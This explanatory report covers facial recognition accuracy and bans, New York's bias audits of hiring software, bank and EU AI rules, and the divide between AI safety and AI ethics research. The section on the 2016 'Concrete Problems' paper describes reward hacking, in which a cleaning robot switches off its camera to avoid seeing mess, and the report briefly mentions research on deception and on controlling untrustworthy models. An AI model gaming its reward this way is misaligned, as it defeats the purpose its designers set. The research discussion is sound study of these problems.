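Grother and colleagues at NIST explain that police investigators often set the match threshold to zero when searching for a suspect, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50. If the suspect is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, and the false positive rate is 100% whatever the suspect's race. The outcome then depends on what an officer does with the list. The researchers cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing faces, but they did not test how officers and software work together.

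Selbst and colleagues also describe a "solutionism trap", in which designers fail to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. A ban on facial recognition is one such solution, and designers would not arrive at it by testing error rates.

### A worked example with a million faces

Suppose a city scans a million faces and the software wrongly matches 0.1% of passers-by to somebody on its watchlist. Police get about 1,000 false alerts. Now suppose that the software had been less accurate for group B, and that engineers make the rates equal without changing the overall rate:

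| | Group A (800,000 people) | Group B (200,000 people) | Total false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rates | 0.05%, or 400 alerts | 0.3%, or 600 alerts | 1,000 |
| Equal rates | 0.1%, or 800 alerts | 0.1%, or 200 alerts | 1,000 |

The change matters to people in group B, whose chance of a false alert falls by two-thirds. But police still stop 1,000 people by mistake, or at least give them a second look. If 50 wanted people are in the crowd and the software spots 45 of them, only about one alert in 23 is correct.

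Engineers could also lower the overall rate of false alerts. At 0.01%, a million scans produce 100 false alerts, but if the city then installs more cameras and scans ten million faces, the total returns to 1,000. Even with software that never made a mistake, the city could record which innocent people had attended a protest or visited a clinic, and greater accuracy would make that record more useful to whoever held it.

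A rate of 0.1% per passer-by is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because the software compares each face with everyone on the watchlist. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison, N is the number of people on the list and the comparisons are independent, the chance of a false alert is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N × f, when N × f is small

With 1,000 people on the list, f, the false positive rate per comparison, has to be about one in a million. NIST's table of false positives uses a looser threshold, at which f is 0.00003 overall and about 3% of passers-by would trigger a false alert. Some identification software does not make a series of separate comparisons, so its operators have to measure the false alert rate directly.

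### Bans, moratoria and the European limits

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other municipal departments from using facial recognition. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the policy review behind the ban to the false arrest of a driver named Denise Green. The board of supervisors approved the ban eight to one. The ordinance also required city departments to get the board's approval for other surveillance technology.

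Most of the people who campaigned for San Francisco's face surveillance ban were not machine learning researchers. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, the coalition included advocates for civil rights, racial justice, immigrants and homeless people. The ordinance gave two reasons for the ban: the technology could worsen racial injustice, and it threatened people's freedom from constant government monitoring. Falling error rates might weaken the first reason, but not the second.

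San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition could cover only what the city controlled, so federal authorities could still use the technology at its airport and port (Security Sales & Integration, *San Francisco Becomes First U.S. City to Ban Facial Recognition Software*, 2019). Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans later that year.

The largest companies restricted their facial recognition businesses in June 2020, during nationwide protests over racism and policing. IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. The protests explain the timing better than the audits, since Gender Shades had been public for more than two years. IBM had released its Diversity in Faces dataset only 17 months before it left the market. Specialist companies such as Clearview AI continued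 to supply the police.

The European Union went further than the companies but stopped short of a complete ban. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must pass a law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act also bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

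Commercial interest helps to explain why the accuracy remedy came sooner. Companies could retrain a program within months and sell a better product, while a ban meant losing customers and required a political majority. Computer scientists could also audit a program's accuracy with public photographs and ordinary customer access, but nobody could measure the loss of anonymity in the same way.

### Accuracy research as evidence for campaigners

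Accuracy research reduced a real harm to the people whom the software most often got wrong, and it gave campaigners numbers to use, even if it may also have distracted from surveillance. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a US senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, also ran its own test. It reported that Amazon's software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to pictures of people who had been arrested, and that a disproportionate number of them were people of colour. The argument then moved from error rates to how police would use the software. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80% instead of the 99% Amazon recommended for police. The ACLU answered that a default setting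 which produced such mistakes was itself dangerous.

Ethicists worked on both sides, some on both at once. Raji and Buolamwini measured the companies' progress, but in an expanded version of their study they warned that threats to privacy and civil liberties would remain as the accuracy gaps narrowed. Several of the researchers who described the framing trap had designed fairness methods themselves, and wrote that they had been "invested in doing this work". They presented their criticism in 2019 at the conference series where Buolamwini and Gebru had presented Gender Shades a year earlier. People with similar training therefore disagreed about where to draw the boundary of the problem.

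### Accuracy, police use and law in 2026

Facial recognition has become much more accurate on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reviewed recent NIST results in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). In March 2026, the best system for comparing two mugshots missed one true match in 500 when NIST set it to allow one false match in a million. In a harder test comparing kiosk pictures with visa photographs, it missed about one in 30. Security camera footage is usually even harder to match.

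Large differences between groups remain. In 2025 the top system wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, compared with about once in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Those comparisons paired people of the same sex, age group and region, which makes false matches more likely. Figures for such narrow groups are also uncertain. A scientist at one company told FAS that the difference between racial groups in practice was only about 1.5-fold.

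More varied data has not fully solved the problem. Researchers built one dataset with equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but found that the Indian and Asian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures. Some leading companies have reduced the differences between groups since 2018, while others have increased them.

About 10% of American police departments use facial recognition, and FAS counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood, though police had no good evidence to support the match. A more accurate program might have helped, but so might a rule against searching with such a poor picture or arresting someone based only on a match.

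Careless police use of facial recognition is an almost neglected risk, although Georgetown University researchers warned about unregulated police searches in 2016 and NIST researchers described the weakness of human review in 2019. Error tables and more varied datasets did not address the problem, and bans did so only in cities that passed them. The FAS report recommends detailed rules for police as well as better software, but it does not cover mass surveillance.

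American law on facial recognition is still patchy. In September 2026 members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance without explicit permission from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). It would also withhold some federal grants from states that do not pass similar bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). New Jersey lawmakers wanted to find out how police use the technology before deciding on limits (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

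The British government is treating facial recognition as both an accuracy problem and a surveillance problem while expanding police use of it. In November 2026 it announced plans for a law that would require independent tests for bias and allow police to use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also describes an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition.

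The Home Office credits a camera trial in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in six months and notes that crime there fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. It does not compare Croydon with similar areas, so the cameras may not have caused the fall. The Home Office also says that a new algorithm for searching recorded images is "highly accurate and without bias". If so, that answers the objection that Gender Shades made famous, but not campaigners' objection to police scanning everyone who walks past.

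## Compliance and New York City's audits of hiring software, 2021 to 2026

In November 2021, the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias and to publish the results. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Britain plans similar independent bias tests for police facial recognition.

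The law is an example of how compliance officers turn a harm into duties that someone can check. A general ban on discriminatory software is hard to enforce, because people disagree about what counts as discrimination and an employer may not know how its software treats different groups. A compliance officer instead asks narrower questions, such as whether an independent auditor tested the software in the past year, whether a summary of the audit is on the company's website, and when applicants received notice. Each answer leaves a record, and an inspector who knows nothing about machine learning can check most of them. But an employer can meet all of these requirements and still use software that discriminates.

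### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) left many details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which adopted final rules in 2023 after two earlier drafts. An employer has to take four steps:

1. Decide whether the law covers the tool. The software must use statistics or machine learning to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, about people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. That output must also be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule other factors such as a manager's opinion.
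2. Get an audit no more than a year before using the tool. The auditor cannot have helped to make or use it, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.
3. Publish a summary that gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared.
4. Tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that the tool will assess them and which characteristics it will consider. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but the employer does not have to provide one.

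An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The employer is responsible even if it rents the software from a vendor, partly because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere.

The city does not approve auditors. As Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), its rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

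### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
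| Women | 200 | 42 | 21% | 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women. A combination can reveal a gap that neither category shows alone, as in the Gender Shades study.

The city took this calculation from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The women's ratio of 0.70 is below that limit. The employer would have had to select 48 women, six more than it did, to reach 0.80.

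The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio is a reason to investigate, and an employer can defend its tool by showing that it measures something the job requires.

Local Law 144 uses the four-fifths rule's formula without its threshold. Unlike the Orange Book's evaluations of secure computers, a New York audit sets no minimum standard for the product. An employer must publish its ratio whatever it is, and one that publishes a 0.70 has complied. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency handles those complaints.

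One of the city's own examples of a properly conducted audit covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 in that audit, but it includes only 12 of them, and a ratio can be unreliable for such a small group. If one more of them had scored well, the ratio would have been 0.44.

### Null compliance

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 employers published both.

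The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law did not cover it. Others may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

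Employers have a lot of control over whether the audit requirement applies to them. Suppose two companies rent the same scoring tool. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, the interview 30% and references 30%. The other gives the score and the interview 40% each and references 20%. The first company needs an audit because the score outweighs every other factor. The second needs one only if the score ever overrules the other factors.

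In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A company's lawyers could have good reason to recommend withholding an audit that found low ratios. Wright and colleagues put the city's maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and publishing a low ratio would give the plaintiffs some of their evidence.

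*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a later and larger collection of 116 audits, published by November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This less favourable result is compatible with the earlier one, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios. All the low ratios involved race, alone or in combination with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

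Missing information makes even these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If x applicants are missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculate the range of possible selection rates for a group like this:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

In the example above, suppose another 40 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 42 ÷ 240, or 17.5%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 82 ÷ 240, or about 34%. The women's ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.14. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group. When they assumed the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to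 28%.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little experience with a tool, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, the scores came from a random number generator, so no one could learn from the results how the tool would treat people.

### Enforcement

The city relied on complaints to find violations, but a job seeker usually can't tell whether an employer used a scoring tool or how much weight it gave the score. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

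In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's first two years of enforcement, to June 2025, "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

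The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Law firms sell this kind of advice, so they have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent. But Levine has said that the city will emphasise enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

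### What the ratio leaves out

An audit under New York City's Local Law 144 does not have to consider age or disability, so it could miss software that automatically rejects older applicants. In 2023 a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit over such software. It was the first US settlement over discrimination by a hiring algorithm.

The audit also does not test whether a tool predicts job performance. Software that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1.00 if enough people applied. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that civil rights law provides a more useful test, which is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the basis for that test,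 the legal protection against practices that have unequal effects, even unintended ones. If that protection weakens, a low ratio in a New York audit will have fewer legal consequences.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often interview only the top scorers. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 40 applicants and 30 of them are men, 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews. The ratio for interviews is 0.33, which the published audit would not show.

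Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless ratios based on a handful of people, but it mostly removes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders from the results.

Compliance habits partly explain this narrowness. The law requires auditors to use the race and sex categories that large employers already report to the EEOC each year, so the audit fits existing paperwork. Politics also contributed. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the public comments about the draft rules, which found that industry lobbying influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the omission of age, disability and pregnancy. The department could have gone beyond race and sex, which the law set as a minimum.

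Age and disability discrimination therefore come close to being neglected risks, but only in the city's new system did they lack legal force. Federal law already covered both. The EEOC published guidance on hiring software and disability in 2022, before the city finished its rules, and the iTutorGroup settlement came a month after the city began enforcing them.

### Model risk management in banks

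Banks have a longer tradition of checking models, and their checks cover some questions that New York's audits omit. In April 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered the models that banks use for tasks such as deciding who gets a loan and estimating losses.

A central idea is "effective challenge", in which people who understand a model but are independent enough to criticise it look for its weaknesses. They need enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. They check whether its assumptions make sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models and records who is responsible for each.

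An employer that followed this approach would compare applicants' scores with their later performance at work, but it would not know how the people it rejected would have performed.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, testing and inventories. But according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

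The regulators' guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to work out their own controls for them. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers alone with many of their concerns about AI. The regulators said they would ask for information about how banks use AI.

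Bank rules also address a different risk from New York's law. The guidance defines model risk as possible "adverse financial consequences", so it mainly covers models that could lose the bank money. A model that turns down creditworthy people in one neighbourhood could seriously harm them while posing little financial risk to the bank. Fair lending laws deal with that problem separately.

### The EU AI Act as product safety law

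The European Union's AI Act borrows a method from product safety regulation. Makers of toys, lifts and medical devices in Europe must show that their products meet safety requirements before selling them, and the Act extends this method to AI systems that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Hiring software is on its list of high-risk uses.

The software's developer has most of the duties. It must assess the risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. For hiring software, the developer then checks its own compliance, with no outside auditor required, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys. Employers' duties include human oversight and telling candidates about the system.

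This puts responsibility on the company that has the code and the training data, which New York's employers and their auditors often lack. Under the text of the Act adopted in 2024, a developer can argue that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task, unless the system profiles people. The developer must document its reasoning and register the system, whereas an employer in New York can decide that its tool is out of scope without telling anyone.

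Product safety law fits discrimination less naturally. A lift that is safe in one office building will probably be safe in a similar one, but the same hiring tool can have different effects at two companies, depending on who applies and where each company sets the passing score. The Act deals with this partly by requiring developers to keep monitoring their systems after selling them.

The EU's 2024 AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring software and other listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late.

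### The case for compliance

Many organisations that want to manage AI risk start with voluntary guidance. The best-known American example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and assign responsibility), map (work out how people will use a system and whom it could harm), measure, and manage. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) uses NIST's definition of risk, which is close to Khlaaf's, in its proposals for the city.

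The framework covers many more harms than Local Law 144, including security failures and environmental damage, but a company can ignore it without breaking any rule. Under Local Law 144, an employer that skips a required audit violates a specific duty on an identifiable date, and the city can fine it. The law also made the city's own failure visible, because the Comptroller could compare what inspectors found with what the rules required.

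Compliance can also settle who has to act. AI Frontiers recommends that AI companies copy financial firms, which make one person responsible for each type of risk and have these people meet regularly. It also recommends internal and external auditors, so that the second group might catch what the first missed. Local Law 144 is weaker on individual responsibility because it makes the employer responsible as an organisation and does not require it to name anyone.

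Some evidence suggests that the law changed behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. The researchers think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. It is unclear whether applicants benefit when an employer gives up its software, because the law does not require anyone to measure the bias of human recruiters.

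Most of the law's faults are in its design, and a later law could correct them. Wright and colleagues would define covered tools by their purpose, so an employer could not avoid an audit by changing how it describes its decisions. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit audits to a public register and want auditors to examine more groups. These changes would make the audits easier to find and harder to avoid, but they would also cost employers more, and industry lobbying had already narrowed the first version.

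## AI safety and AI ethics as separate research fields, 2016 to 2026

Many of the researchers who criticised New York's hiring audits work in AI ethics, the field that studies fairness, accountability, power and harm to particular groups. AI safety developed alongside it, and both fields took their present shape between about 2016 and 2018. Both aim to protect people from AI, but their members mostly publish in different places, rely on different kinds of evidence and seldom write papers together.

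### A cleaning robot and five problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) restated the worry behind Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, that a machine might pursue the wrong objective too well, as a set of ordinary machine learning problems. Nobody at the time could test the paperclip maximizer itself in a laboratory, and the six researchers thought that talk of superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, who later described the engineering and philosophy approaches.

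They defined an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. The designer might have chosen the wrong objective, might have been unable to check the right one often enough, or might have trained the system badly. An imaginary robot that cleans offices illustrates five problems of this kind:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to reach a mess.
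- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask somebody about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

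Suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching a mess and loses one for every second it takes. The direct route takes four seconds and breaks a vase, while the detour takes five. The robot breaks the vase, because 6 points are better than 5. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the office:

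score = task reward − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here s₀ is the office's starting state, s is its current state, d measures the difference between them, and λ is the penalty for each unit of change. If a broken vase counts as one unit and λ is 3, the direct route scores only 3 points and the robot takes the detour.

If a colleague moves a chair, that also counts as one unit. The robot loses 3 points for something it did not do, and it can gain 2 by spending a second pushing the chair back. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a robot would resist every change, including changes that other people want. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed still. The robot would then lose no points for the chair, because the colleague would have moved it anyway. But staying still can also do harm, for example if the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

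Researchers also considered penalising the robot's influence, measured by how precisely it can control what happens next. A button that cuts electricity to a million houses scores very low on that measure, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. None of these ideas solved the problem, but researchers could now run experiments on it.

The new description also narrowed the causes that researchers considered to poorly chosen objectives and poor training, and the remedies to better machine learning. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they treated accidents as a separate class of problem, which at this stage looked like a division of labour.

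### Two conferences and an objection from real accidents

Two conferences on the social effects of AI began in 2018, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and what is now the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Buolamwini and Gebru presented Gender Shades at the latter that year. Both conferences brought computer scientists who studied fairness together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to research on biased algorithms, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. It traces AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory and, more recently, to a community that wants to prevent human extinction.

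AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it. Its researchers publish at the large machine learning conferences, as preprints and on web forums.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases that matched three of the five problems from 2016. For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, which companies test on public roads to collect data. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian as she crossed outside a crosswalk. The car's operator had been looking at a phone, and Uber's managers could check how operators behaved but "rarely did so". The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

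A Tesla driver died in Florida in 2016 when the car's Autopilot did not distinguish a white truck from the sky. Safety researchers have studied how to design AI systems that people can interrupt, but that feature was not enough in this case. The driver could have overridden Autopilot but relied on it too much and did not react in time.

IBM's Watson was supposed to recommend cancer treatments at a hospital in Houston, which spent $62 million on the project over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. Regulators then approved an important new drug based on 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their guidelines, but Watson could not learn a new recommendation from four cases. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

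Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers should study engineering practice, learn from real cases and consult the people a system affects. If the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) kept breaking vases, they might ask who receives the complaints and whether that person can take the robot out of service. They also object that the 2016 paper treats side effects as something only a finished system causes. People can suffer while a company is still building the system, for example when it pays workers badly to label disturbing images.

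Three hand-picked cases can't show how often organisations are to blame. The Uber and Tesla software also made mistakes that better training might have prevented, so the 2016 list seems incomplete rather than wrong. The objection also came from within engineering. Roel Dobbe has a master's degree in systems and control and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe later directed a similar argument at the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments.

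### Growth and standards of evidence

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share about AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The share about AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

They also recorded the methods and evidence in each paper. One paper can use several kinds:

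| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Internal workings of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Most ethics papers, like most safety papers, rely on automated metrics, but they are about ten times as likely to study people. Few safety papers use the kind of evidence that would reveal organisational failure, so it is close to being a neglected risk within academic AI safety, even though accident investigators documented it and Raji and Dobbe pointed it out.

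Silva and Oduro argue that how safety researchers define their field determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Some research found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this as an ethics problem, even though the filters are safety measures.

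Part of this result follows from the classification rules. Silva and Oduro told their model to count social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as an AI safety problem, and they gave it only titles and abstracts. They acknowledge this problem, so they also checked the words researchers used to describe racial harm, regardless of a paper's field. Only three of 254 papers on race used safety vocabulary.

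Their definition of safety was also narrow, leaving out general work on robustness and explanation. A broader definition would change the date when safety overtook ethics. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks.

Even under the narrower definition, few papers were about catastrophes. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers covered dangerous capabilities, biological risk, deception or methods for controlling untrustworthy models. Far more were about how models work internally, how to break their safeguards or how to train them to behave. Safety research often appears outside conferences, so these figures understate the total work on catastrophic risk.

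Some of the difference in evidence also comes from the problem that safety researchers study. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show what it will not do, even under attack. A 99.9% success rate is little evidence of safety if the remaining 0.1% includes a disaster. A catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to interview, so safety researchers have reason to study models instead.

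That reasoning calls for unusually careful checking. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and because the sample was very small, the true share with such checks could be as high as 28%.

### How often the fields engage with each other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from the two fields. The 1,775 ethics papers came from two conferences, AIES and FAccT. Safety has no conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

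A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measured how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions. Integration measured how far it combined the two fields' ideas. A paper that mentions fairness once in its introduction scores low on both, while one that develops a joint method for both fields can score high on both. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four groups:

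| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexisting | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Confrontational | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Of the papers that the model could process in full, 95.4% were disengaged. Another 19 had no full text online. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. For example, some argue that warnings about loss of control assume abilities that real systems lack. Safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields or to discuss ethical concerns alongside safety concerns.

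The 95.4% figure shows how specialised the papers are, but it is weak evidence of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. Low scores don't show such a refusal, because someone who writes about a single component of a neural network may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination.

The scores are uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three smaller groups. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, but their judgments were then no longer independent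 of the model's.

The researchers also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If 2% of all the papers in that category actually bridged the fields, that would add 67 papers and more than double the number of bridging papers.

The two fields share more concerns than these counts suggest. Researchers in both study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, poor records of training data, malicious use and weak governance. They often ask different questions about the same fault, as they would about the hospital's triage software, but one study could sometimes answer both sets of questions.

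The two fields overlap most directly on human values. About a third of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, and a quarter with how models learn what people want. Confrontational papers covered the same subjects, and some discussed whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for an AI system. None of the bridging papers dealt with resistance to attacks, although 20% of the disengaged papers did. This gap matters in practice because a safeguard designed for one field's purpose can cause harm that the other field studies, as the toxicity filters did.

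### Who works with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and classified researchers by the keywords in their work. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships stayed within one field.

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. If a safety researcher has written with somebody who has written with an ethics researcher, the chain has two steps. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected within five steps. When the field labels were shuffled at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the two fields are further apart than chance would predict.

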